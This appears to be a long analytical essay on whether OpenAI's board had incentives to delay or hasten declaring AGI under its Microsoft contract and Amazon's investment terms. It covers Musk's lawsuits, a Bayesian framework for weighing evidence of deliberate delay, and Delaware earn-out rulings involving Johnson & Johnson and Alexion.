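In June 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause and that OpenAI had so far refused. Reuters' account, carried by the South African news site TechCentral, added that months of talks had not produced an agreement and that OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to become a public benefit corporation. Microsoft was withholding that approval. In a joint statement, the companies said only that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic.

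By late July, Microsoft and OpenAI seemed close to a deal. Bloomberg's *Microsoft nears OpenAI agreement for ongoing tech access* (2025) reports that Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. The negotiators had started with the size of Microsoft's stake in the new company and ended up renegotiating most of the relationship. Microsoft wanted to avoid suddenly losing access to OpenAI's technology before 2030, and the terms under discussion would let it use OpenAI's latest models even if OpenAI decided that it had reached AGI. Bloomberg's sources expected such an agreement to remove a major obstacle to the restructuring, which means that OpenAI was using the clause as leverage whether or not it ever threatened to declare AGI. Outlook Business reports that the negotiators were also redefining the AGI milestone while they worked out Microsoft's revenue share and stake.

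Microsoft was apparently more worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early than too late. According to Fortune (2025), it feared that OpenAI would prematurely declare a high-performing model to be AGI. This is fairly good evidence about OpenAI's incentives, because Microsoft had read the contract and knew what OpenAI paid for computing. If Microsoft had been sure that OpenAI was too dependent to declare AGI, it would have had little reason to bargain so hard over the clause. But the reports rely on anonymous sources, and people involved in a negotiation often have their own reasons for talking to journalists.

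The October 2025 agreement looks like a partial buyout in which the companies mostly exchanged permissions. OpenAI got its restructuring, and Microsoft got a longer licence and the expert panel, which Fortune called a win for Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and let OpenAI develop products with other companies, in exchange for OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

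OpenAI traded away only part of the clause in its agreement with Microsoft, because its revenue share still depended on AGI. Until the companies ended that arrangement in April 2026, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. The agreement also removed Microsoft's right of first refusal, which made it easier for OpenAI to find other suppliers, so it would have had less to fear from a dispute.

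### Amazon's conditional investment

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI on terms that may have given OpenAI another reason to declare AGI early. While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported, citing three people, that Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Sharma relayed the report for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, but Reuters could not immediately verify it.

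Amazon's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give most of the final terms but leave out an important one, the milestones that would oblige Amazon to buy more shares. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its stock in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could also choose to buy them earlier. The obligation would expire at the end of 2028.

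The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the definition is blacked out. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares if OpenAI met the contract's other conditions. The published text does not show whether the event was AGI or whether anyone outside OpenAI had to confirm it.

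Journalists have interpreted the gap differently. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire thought Altman had signalled otherwise when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Altman could have said this truthfully even if AGI was the milestone, because reaching AGI would have triggered Amazon's payment, whereas it would have ended Microsoft's rights.

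If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI's incentive to declare it was smaller than the $35 billion Amazon would pay, because OpenAI would have to give Amazon shares in return. The contract covers 50,895,254 shares at about $688 each. Amazon would have a reason to buy them without waiting for a milestone if they became worth more than that, while OpenAI would gain by forcing the purchase if they became worth less. For example, if the shares were worth half the contract price, OpenAI would receive $35 billion for $17.5 billion of stock. The contract did give Amazon some protection if OpenAI issued cheaper shares to others.

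OpenAI would therefore have been most tempted to declare AGI when its business was doing badly. In the first worked example, it waited because declaring would have left it $5 billion worse off. If its shares had fallen by more than a seventh, Amazon would have overpaid by more than $5 billion, and OpenAI would have gained by declaring. Investors would have had good reason to distrust a declaration made then. A stock-market listing would also have forced Amazon to buy, so OpenAI would have needed the AGI milestone only if it couldn't list.

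Amazon paid the full $50 billion although neither event had happened. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which drew on Amazon's filing of 31 July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

The Financial Times, as relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, gave a likely reason. It reported that OpenAI had neither listed nor achieved a major breakthrough in AI (the newspaper's description of the second condition). People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over whether the Amazon deal broke its own agreement with OpenAI. If this account is right,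 a dispute with Microsoft unrelated to any AGI declaration was enough to make Amazon hesitate over $35 billion. OpenAI would have had to count such losses in the cost of declaring AGI against Microsoft's wishes.

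## The argument that a dependent board would keep postponing

The best-known accusation that OpenAI would delay declaring AGI comes from the lawsuit Musk filed against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. In paragraph 112 of his complaint, Musk predicted that the directors would have "every reason to delay" deciding that the company had reached AGI. He compared AGI to "Tomorrow", the song from the musical *Annie*, because it would always be a day away. In the meantime, he argued, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's latest models and the public would stay shut out.

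The argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's board decides whether the company has reached AGI.
2. Microsoft profits for as long as the board does not declare AGI.
3. The board that followed Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 depends on Microsoft and knows too little about AI to judge for itself.
4. The board will therefore keep postponing a declaration.

The first premise matched OpenAI's public statements but omitted Microsoft's say over the profit test in the 2023 terms. Mentioning that say would have helped Musk's case, because Microsoft could use it without controlling any directors.

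The second premise is true, although most of the profit was still to come. Quartz (2026) reports testimony that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, less than the $13 billion it had agreed to invest.

But Microsoft's interest in delay matters only if OpenAI's directors share it or have to accept it, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

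### The board change of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified in 2026 that he had not known about the dismissal beforehand. The board was evidently independent enough to make a major decision without consulting Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers.

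The board could not sustain its decision to remove Altman. By Musk's account, Nadella was furious. He invited Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory at Microsoft and made clear that other OpenAI employees could join them on the same salary. A lawyer for OpenAI warned Toner that investors could sue the directors if the company failed. Altman returned on 21 November, on the condition that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors included Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist.

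The aftermath of Sam Altman's dismissal is the best evidence for Musk's third premise. The directors clearly had the power to dismiss him, yet within a week three of the four who remained after the dismissal had lost their seats. Anyone on the new board who considered declaring AGI against Microsoft's wishes would have remembered that.

Musk alleged that Altman picked the new directors and that Microsoft approved them. He had little evidence in 2024, but more came out at the trial. GeekWire describes messages in which Microsoft executives and Altman discussed possible directors in the days after his dismissal. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving the new members. Toberoff's account is an opposing lawyer's summary, and discussing candidates doesn't prove that Microsoft could reject them. Still, Microsoft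 had at least some say in who would decide when its licence ended.

This episode is a poor basis for predicting delay because Altman and Microsoft were on the same side in November 2023, when both wanted him back. They would probably have been on opposite sides over a declaration of AGI, as they were when they bargained over the clause in 2025. A board that did whatever Altman wanted might therefore have declared AGI too early.

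Musk answered, in a second lawsuit in federal court, that the two companies had effectively become one. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, joined him as a plaintiff. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Verified First Amended Complaint*, allege a "de facto merger" and write that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft". This claim is hard to reconcile with the negotiations of 2025. Microsoft would not have spent months trying to remove the AGI clause from its contract if it already controlled the people who could invoke it.

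Musk and Zilis also sort OpenAI's past directors into those who were independent and those whose interests matched Altman's. Of the nine directors in 2022, they count only three as independent: Toner, McCauley and Zilis herself. They put Sutskever and D'Angelo in the second group, yet both were on the board that dismissed Altman a year later, and Sutskever lost his seat over it. A director's job and investments don't seem to predict votes very reliably.

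The same list contains a more direct conflict of interest than anything Musk alleged about Taylor or Summers. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, joined Microsoft's board in March 2017 and also sat on OpenAI's board until about March 2023. So for years before November 2023, one of the people entitled to vote on whether AGI had arrived was also a director of the company that would lose its rights if it had.

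### Computing, unpaid investment and the observer seat

OpenAI needed enormous computing power. In its reply to the federal suit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-3 had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, a model only two years older. Musk argued that OpenAI would be "incapacitated" if Microsoft withheld its cloud services.

Microsoft also owed OpenAI money when the board dismissed Altman. According to Musk, it had paid only a fraction, which he did not specify, of the $10 billion it had committed. An investor who pays in instalments keeps some leverage until the last one. Microsoft might have broken its contract by withholding the money or the computers, but OpenAI could hardly have waited two years for a court ruling if it couldn't train its models.

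Musk and Zilis also allege that OpenAI spent less than $230,000 on all Microsoft products and services in the two and a half years after Microsoft's 2019 investment, a period in which it released GPT-3. They infer that Microsoft was selling computing far below cost. Microsoft may instead have supplied much of its investment as computing, since OpenAI describes the $1 billion of 2019 as part of a deal to provide computing. Either way, OpenAI was getting its most important resource from Microsoft on terms that no other supplier was likely to match.

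In April 2025, OpenAI denied that it had become "inextricably dependent" on Microsoft's cloud and stated that Microsoft "is not OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider". By then it had a deal with Oracle. The denial is weak evidence about November 2023, when OpenAI had no such deal and was still receiving Microsoft's money. Musk's premise that OpenAI depended on Microsoft was therefore a good description of OpenAI when he sued in early 2024, but it became less accurate as OpenAI found other suppliers.

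Microsoft may not have been willing to use its leverage. In an interview shortly after Altman's dismissal, Nadella told customers not to worry "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computers to carry on. In court in 2026 he stressed Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI instead. Each statement suited its audience. If the first was accurate, Microsoft could have punished a declaration of AGI with little harm to itself, whereas the second implies that doing so would have seriously damaged Microsoft. The second is more believable, because Microsoft pressed for Altman's return rather than letting OpenAI collapse.

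After Altman came back, Microsoft also got a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. The seat would have been useful mainly for early warning of an AGI declaration. If the directors had begun to discuss one, Microsoft could have objected, offered concessions or called its lawyers before they voted. Microsoft gave up the seat on 9 July 2024, when competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its ties to OpenAI. Four months later Musk and Zilis repeated that the board had "every reason to delay". Without the seat, Microsoft would have found it harder to see a declaration coming, but OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for computing and money.

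### What the new directors knew

Musk complained that the new board lacked expertise in AI, which is partly right. On the old board, Toner and McCauley worked on AI policy, so Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was probably the director best able to judge a claim about a model's abilities. Of the new directors, at least Taylor knew the industry, as he launched a company in February 2024 that builds AI chatbots.

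A board that couldn't judge a model would probably delay declaring AGI, though it might instead be talked into declaring it too soon. Microsoft's rights continued unless the directors acted to end them. Directors who feel out of their depth usually ask for more information, and Microsoft would have kept its licence each time they did. They would also have had to ask Altman's staff for that information, so their lack of expertise gave more influence to him than to Microsoft.

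### Why the board might have declared AGI anyway

The 2024 complaint bases its prediction on Microsoft's financial interest and leaves out OpenAI's. In the payoff model, OpenAI gains by ending Microsoft's rights once it can get computing power elsewhere. Directors who cared only about OpenAI's profits might then have been eager to declare AGI.

Musk and Zilis cite OpenAI's financial interest in delay as well as Microsoft's. Their argument could work if OpenAI's founders had agreed, as Musk maintained, to make their technology open to the public, and if that promise applied to AGI. Declaring AGI would then have stopped both companies from selling OpenAI's best model exclusively. OpenAI would have gained nothing by cutting Microsoft off, and both companies would have preferred to wait.

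This makes the charge much stronger, but only if the promise was real. OpenAI cites a January 2016 exchange in which Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed. Altman later said that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, but that also leaves open whether the nonprofit would have given it away, sold it or licensed it to OpenAI's own company. OpenAI's executives might reasonably have expected to keep selling it.

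The directors also had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, which they would have broken by delaying a declaration to protect Microsoft's income. Musk himself writes that the board "has never had a fiduciary duty to investors". However, a duty restrains people mainly when someone is likely to enforce it. Musk asked California's attorney general to join the federal suit as a plaintiff, but by November 2024 the attorney general had not agreed. The duty therefore would not have deterred a careless director, though it may well have influenced a conscientious one.

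### Whether GPT-4 was already AGI

Besides predicting delay, Musk claimed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was already AGI. He asked the court to rule that it was outside Microsoft's licence. If he was right, the board was almost a year late in declaring AGI when he sued.

Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. He reports that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. It also got 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He concludes from such results that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks".

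OpenAI's Charter requires much more. Its definition refers to "most economically valuable work", and a wide variety of tasks can still be a small part of all the work people do. The bar exam takes a couple of days, while a lawyer may have to run a case for years, question witnesses and notice when a client is lying. The definition also requires a system to be highly autonomous, and answering one exam question after another can't show that. Musk himself concedes that models like GPT-4 produce their answers a piece at a time and cannot go back and correct a mistake.

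He also relied on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers on their early experiments with GPT-4. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology and compared its answers with those of ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model. Musk quotes their view that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level" and that the model could fairly be called an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

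Musk treated the paper as close to a confession because it came from inside the company with the most to lose if GPT-4 was AGI. The paper deserves some weight for that reason, but it doesn't support his claim. A system that comes close to human performance has not outperformed humans, and an incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI. Musk quotes the word "incomplete" several times and still writes that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI". The paper may count slightly against his theory, because a company anxious to avoid calling GPT-4 AGI would presumably not have let its researchers put the term in a title.

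Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, whose removal Musk objects to, were on the board for the eight months between GPT-4's release and Altman's dismissal, and they did not declare GPT-4 to be AGI either. If failing to declare it proves that a board is captive, then the board Musk held up as independent was captive too. A much simpler explanation is that hardly any of the directors thought GPT-4 met the definition.

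Musk's second candidate for AGI was a rumoured OpenAI project called Q*. He alleged that the board dismissed Altman partly because of a breakthrough on AGI. If so, the old board was taking the question of AGI seriously just before it lost power. The board's announcement instead cited Altman's lack of candour, and by November 2024 Musk and Zilis attributed the breakthrough story to news reports. They had also softened the claim about GPT-4, writing that many people had celebrated it as "a form of general intelligence".

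OpenAI's reply describes GPT-4 as "on the path to AGI", which implies that GPT-4 was not yet AGI. The reply also describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. The first condition is not in the Charter or the 2019 contract. OpenAI's lawyers were probably just giving the court some background, but a board that adopted their wording would have had another reason to postpone declaring AGI.

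GPT-4's shortcomings show that the board had no AGI to declare in February 2024. They don't refute paragraph 112, which was a forecast of what the directors would do once a system met the definition.

### What the courts decided

OpenAI called Musk's state suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its first court filing, Fortune reported in March 2024. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and sued in federal court in August. By November his complaint had grown to 26 counts, from breach of contract to racketeering. The decision about AGI does not appear in any count's title, and it had become secondary in a case about money and control.

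Two of Musk's claims reached the jury in 2026. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and that they and others had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI argued that he had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal, the time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he had known enough to sue before August 2021, and the second if he had known enough before August 2022. He testified that he concluded OpenAI was straying from its mission only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, which would have put both claims within the limits.

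The nine jurors did not accept this, and on 18 May 2026, after about two hours, they unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

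The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, not whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, according to The Decoder (2026). Steven Molo, another of Musk's lawyers, told the Daily Journal, "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust." The court also didn't decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, whether Microsoft controlled the board or whether any director had put off a declaration. The finding about timing doesn't bear on delay, because Musk could have known by 2021 that OpenAI had turned commercial without anyone being able to know that its board would fail to recognise an AGI it had not yet built.

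Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. In late May his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial, on his antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. Musk could win both the appeal and the antitrust claims without a court deciding whether OpenAI's board delayed declaring AGI.

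## How to tell deliberate delay from honest doubt

Outsiders can't tell from a board's silence alone whether it is hiding AGI or sincerely doubts that it has AGI. They need evidence of what the directors knew and why they waited.

### What an accuser has to show

Deliberate delay means postponing a declaration for commercial reasons after the decision-maker's own evidence meets the agreed definition. Anyone who accuses a board of it has to show that:

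1. the board's own evidence met the agreed definition by a certain date;
2. the board acknowledged this later, or not at all;
3. the commercial stake caused the gap.

The first requirement rules out many accusations. The decision-maker must have evidence that the system meets the applicable definition of AGI. A critic's opinion that the system is AGI isn't enough, nor is the system meeting a different definition that the critic prefers.

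A company normally takes some time to acknowledge evidence of AGI, since directors have to read the results and may sensibly ask someone to repeat the tests. The best way to judge the delay is to compare it with how long the same company takes to act on results of similar importance when no money depends on them. If it usually confirms and announces a breakthrough within two months but takes fourteen over AGI, it should explain the extra year.

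The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because an accuser has to show that the same directors, with the same evidence, would have declared AGI sooner if no money had been at stake. Directors often have several reasons for waiting. A director might distrust a test, worry about public alarm and also know that the company would lose its cheap computing after a declaration.

Delaware's courts have dealt with mixed motives in disputes over company sales. In *Lazard v. Qinetiq* (2015), a buyer had promised not to divert revenue with the intent of reducing a later payment to the sellers. *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024), a ruling from the state's business court, explains that avoiding the payment had to be part of the buyer's motive but did not have to be its only motive. The same standard seems right for delays in declaring AGI, because otherwise a board could escape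 blame by having one legitimate reason to wait.

These requirements don't cover a company that avoids the decisive test for commercial reasons, because such a company never has the evidence. An accuser would have to prove that the company could have run the test and chose not to because of what it might find.

### Innocent reasons to wait

The definition of AGI may be too vague to apply, as "most economically valuable work" arguably is. If vagueness is the real reason for waiting, people with nothing at stake should also disagree about whether the system qualifies. If nearly all of them think it does and only the company's directors are unsure, vagueness is a poor explanation for the delay.

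The directors may also doubt that the system is as capable as its test scores suggest. Models often do better on tests than on real work, partly because test questions can leak into their training data. A board with this doubt can order more realistic tests and should be able to say what result would change its mind.

A cautious director may think the system is probably AGI and still want to be surer. A false declaration could mislead governments and lead to a lawsuit, and it would be hard to take back. Waiting for near certainty is reasonable if a false alarm would do much more harm than a late announcement. But a cautious company should be cautious in its other decisions too. Its caution is selective if it wants another year of tests before calling a model AGI but sells the same model to hospitals after a fortnight's testing.

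People also raise their standards as machines improve, usually without any thought of money. Many thought chess required real intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Afterwards, chess seemed more a matter of fast calculation. A director could change their mind about writing software in the same way. This is harder to excuse under a contract, because the parties have agreed on a definition, and a director who applies a stricter one is no longer applying the contract. The exception is a definition whose meaning changes as machines improve, as that of "economically valuable work" arguably does when machines take over jobs.

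A board that was delaying for money would of course give one of these reasons.

### Which evidence separates the two

Evidence helps only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. A public statement that the company has not reached AGI is almost worthless by this measure, because honest and dishonest boards would both make it. This table ranks more useful kinds of evidence, with the strongest first:

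| Evidence | Why a delaying board might produce it | How an honest board might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal assessments contradict public ones | The directors know the answer and hide it | Staff disagree, and critics quote only the boldest memo |
| The company cancels tests or withholds results | A strong result would force a decision | Tests cost money, and results can reveal trade secrets |
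| The company changes its definition after seeing results | The system has met the old definition | The results exposed a real flaw in the old definition |
| The company uses different standards for different audiences | It wants customers to think the system can do any job, but not its partner | Salespeople exaggerate, and lawyers choose words more carefully |
| Statements shift when the stake shifts | Executives are following the money | The technology changed during the same months |

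Internal assessments come first because they are direct evidence of what the company believed. Their value depends on who wrote them and when. A report to the board from the head of testing, written before any dispute, is much stronger evidence than an excited message from one engineer.

When a company cancels a test, the timing matters most. Stopping a test in the week its early results look impressive gives more reason to suspect deliberate delay than cutting the whole testing budget by a fifth. Timing also matters when a company changes its definition of AGI, since a change made before the results come in is ordinary drafting. So does the direction of the change, because a board that makes its definition easier to meet is very unlikely to be trying to delay.

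Shifting statements rank last as evidence because they are easy to find. Executives of AI companies talk about AGI so often that a patient critic can nearly always find two quotations that conflict. But these shifts can help show that money caused the delay, which a damning test report can't do by itself. They are most useful when the accuser already has stronger evidence of what the board knew.

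### How far the evidence should move an observer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that a board is deliberately delaying. She then learns that the board changed its definition of AGI after seeing test results. She thinks 60 percent of delaying boards would do this, twice the 30 percent she expects among honest ones, so her estimate should rise to about 46 percent.

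Imagine 100 boards in this position, of which 30 are delaying and 70 are honest. Eighteen of the delaying boards change their definitions, and so do 21 of the honest ones. That makes 39 boards with changed definitions, and 18 of those 39 are delaying, or about 46 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

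The observer should take the accusation more seriously, but she should still think the board is probably honest. An accuser with only this evidence would lose in a civil court, which usually requires proof that something is more likely than not. If the initial probability of deliberate delay is 30 percent, the evidence would have to be more than two and a third times as likely under deliberate delay as under honest doubt to meet that standard.

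The result depends heavily on the starting point and the strength of the evidence:

| Starting probability of delay | Evidence | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Twice as likely under delay | 18% |
| 30% | Twice as likely under delay | 46% |
| 30% | Two independent pieces, each twice as likely | 63% |
| 30% | Ten times as likely under delay | 81% |

Two newspaper stories about the same leaked memo are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence. Counting them as two would turn a losing case into a winning one.

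A search that finds nothing is also evidence. If the observer reads all the board's papers and finds that it never changed its definition, 61 of the 100 imaginary boards still fit, and 12 of those are delaying. Her estimate of the chance that the board is delaying should then fall to about 20 percent. She can draw this conclusion only if she was able to read the papers.

### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robot

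Judges have faced a similar problem in disputes over earn-outs. When one company buys another, it may pay part of the price at once and the rest, the earn-out, only if the acquired business reaches agreed milestones. The buyer now runs the business, so it controls how much effort goes into reaching a milestone that would require it to pay more.

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a start-up that made surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more for reaching ten milestones. Eight depended on clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, mostly for a robot called iPlatform. Before the purchase, J&J estimated an 85 percent chance of the first iPlatform clearance and a 75 percent chance of the later ones. It missed all ten milestones and paid none of the extra money.

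J&J was also developing its own robot, Verb, which was years behind schedule. Within days of completing its purchase of Auris, J&J began planning a contest between Verb and Auris's robot, iPlatform. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare a months-old prototype for seven difficult operations. J&J judged iPlatform the better robot, then merged it with Verb and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team.

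Will had internal documents showing what J&J's managers were thinking. Alex Gorsky, the chief executive, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the estimate still assumed J&J would pay for all the Auris milestones. Another executive then told Gorsky that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", meaning the earn-out. Gorsky let the plan go ahead. Under the contract, J&J could not take the cost of the earn-out into account, and this exchange came close to a written admission that it had done so. Employees also worried in text messages that a slide showing the resulting delay could be "used against us in litigation".

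J&J's explanation changed as well. In April 2020 its accounts reduced the value of the iPlatform and sales milestones to zero, which gave it a paper profit of $983.6 million. It blamed the FDA, which had closed the approval route named in the contract. But J&J's regulatory staff had already concluded that the replacement route would take Verb about as long. After the sellers sued that October, J&J began to blame technical faults in iPlatform, a defence Will considered "tactical backfilling".

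J&J argued that it had spent more than $2.25 billion on the Auris programme, which suggests serious effort. But Will found that the total included work on Verb and the cost of defending this lawsuit. J&J had also spent a third of it after abandoning iPlatform. An AI company could likewise spend heavily on testing without ever funding the test that would show whether it had reached AGI.

The sellers lost their contract claims over Auris's other robot, Monarch, even though J&J would save $100 million for each of two Monarch milestones it missed. One milestone required a J&J catheter that the FDA had not approved for use in the lungs, and J&J failed to persuade the FDA that it needed no special permission to study the catheter there. The team working towards the other milestone was 15 percent understaffed. Will thought J&J had made mistakes but that its effort was still reasonable, because it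 had met with the FDA repeatedly, completed animal studies and won conditional permission for a trial. She found that J&J had breached the same contract over the first robot, but for Monarch, a financial motive and a missed deadline were not enough to prove a breach.

J&J did have to pay for the catheter milestone, but the reason was fraud. Gorsky had told Auris's founder that this payment was practically certain, without mentioning that a patient had died in a study of the catheter and that the FDA was investigating. J&J's negotiating team had learned of the death ten days earlier.

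In September 2024, Will awarded the sellers more than $1 billion. J&J appealed but, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling of 12 January 2026, mostly did not contest the findings about how it had treated iPlatform (LeGrow, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). The court upheld most of the award but reversed the finding on the first iPlatform milestone, which accounted for about $300 million of the original award (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*). Two weeks after the ruling, the lower court entered a final judgment of approximately $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

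### Alexion and the antibody

The drug company Alexion is a closer parallel than J&J to a board that will not acknowledge AGI, because Alexion reached a milestone and refused to admit it, whereas J&J never reached its milestones. Zurn (2024) describes the case in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*. In November 2018 Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody to treat autoimmune diseases, for $400 million and promised another $800 million for eight milestones.

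The first milestone was worth $130 million and depended on a successful early trial in people. The contract defined success by five criteria, and the parties disagreed about only two. Zurn interpreted those two, compared them with the trial data and ruled that Alexion owed the money. The sellers did not have to prove why Alexion had refused to pay. When a contract defines a milestone this precisely, a judge can rule that it was met without deciding whether the buyer delayed deliberately.

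The sellers also claimed that Alexion had wrongly given up on the remaining milestones, and this claim depended on Alexion's conduct. Much of the early delay had innocent causes, as most of the drug supply turned out to be contaminated and COVID-19 interrupted the trials. The sellers accepted that Alexion had acted reasonably when it paused one trial in March 2020. As late as June 2021, Alexion's head of research saw a reason to "continue moving forward aggressively".

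The next month AstraZeneca bought Alexion and promised $500 million in recurring savings, which Alexion's managers had to find. In September new data showed that volunteers' immune systems were reacting to the drug. Alexion began to describe this as unexpected, although an employee wrote in an email that it was "not a new finding". Within days, a vice president wrote that the company was likely to stop development. He wanted a decision before the end of the quarter, so that the cost would appear in that quarter's results.

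Alexion's staff then drew up a plan to continue development if the immune reaction did not affect the drug's safety or effectiveness. An AstraZeneca expert had little concern about the reaction, and in November an outside expert concluded that the trial could resume, but Alexion ended the programme in December. It had some grounds for doubt, because its scientists could not explain why the drug was building up in volunteers' bodies. But Zurn found that ending the programme broke Alexion's promise to make commercially reasonable efforts.

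Alexion had also lowered its estimates of the drug's chance of success before it stopped, from 30 to 10 percent for one disease and from 34 to 10 percent for another, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Zurn found that the witnesses could not agree on how the company calculated these figures, which combined the subjective judgments of several employees. An AI company's internal estimate of how close it is to AGI would have the same weakness, so it is good evidence only if someone can explain where it came from.

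In June 2025 the court awarded the sellers more than $180 million for the abandoned milestones, Goodwin reports. In the damages opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, the court calculated expected values by multiplying each payment by the chance of earning it. For example, a $100 million milestone with a 20 percent chance of success would be worth $20 million. A court could use the same method if a company had cut short work that might have shown it had AGI.

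The case was still unfinished on 3 August 2026, when the parties were settling the terms of the final judgment. An ordinary appeal has to wait for that judgment. The court had already found that some of the drug supply Alexion bought with Syntimmune did not meet the promised standards, which entitled Alexion to about $12 million. That day, Zurn (2026), in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, decided how to calculate interest on the $130 million, which Alexion had owed since October 2022.

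In both cases, the sellers could demand the buyer's internal records because they had sued. The J&J trial had 6,209 joint exhibits, and the Alexion trial had more than 3,400. Without those records, outsiders would have seen only a robot that ran late and a drug the company stopped developing, and such delays and cancellations are common in medicine.

### What the party in control owes the other

Every contract under Delaware law includes an unwritten duty of good faith and fair dealing. LeGrow explains that when a contract gives one party discretion over something central, that party may not use that discretion to defeat the purpose of the bargain. A board might well break this duty if it privately admitted that it had AGI but refused to declare it in order to let a favoured partner keep making money, and the refusal harmed another party to the contract.

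But the duty of good faith is narrow. The Auris contract tied the first iPlatform milestone to a particular FDA route, which the FDA then closed. Will ruled that good faith required J&J to pursue the replacement. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the parties could have foreseen such a change and provided for it. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and Crough, 2026) advises companies to write such possibilities into their contracts. A similar argument could arise over AGI if a collection of models could do most human work but the contract required "a system".

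A court can judge delay much more easily when a company has promised in writing to make an effort. J&J had promised to treat the Auris robots as it usually treated a "priority" device. Its only comparable device was Velys, a robot for orthopaedic surgery. J&J had started Velys with a simple design, paid staff bonuses for quick clearance, and never made Velys compete with another robot to survive. Alexion's contract instead compared its efforts with those of a similar company. Reports about the AGI clause don't mention any promise by OpenAI to test its models promptly or to put the results before its board.

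Courts also apply the prevention doctrine, under which a party can't escape an obligation because a condition was not met if its own breach of contract was a material reason for the failure. In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021), a private equity firm had agreed to buy a maker of cake decorations and had promised to try to arrange the loans to pay for it. The firm did not try hard enough, then argued that without the loans it did not have to buy. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered it to complete the purchase.

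These duties don't fit the AGI clause well. J&J and Alexion saved money when they missed a milestone, and the people they would have paid had a strong reason to sue. Microsoft had no such reason, because it stood to gain from a late declaration.

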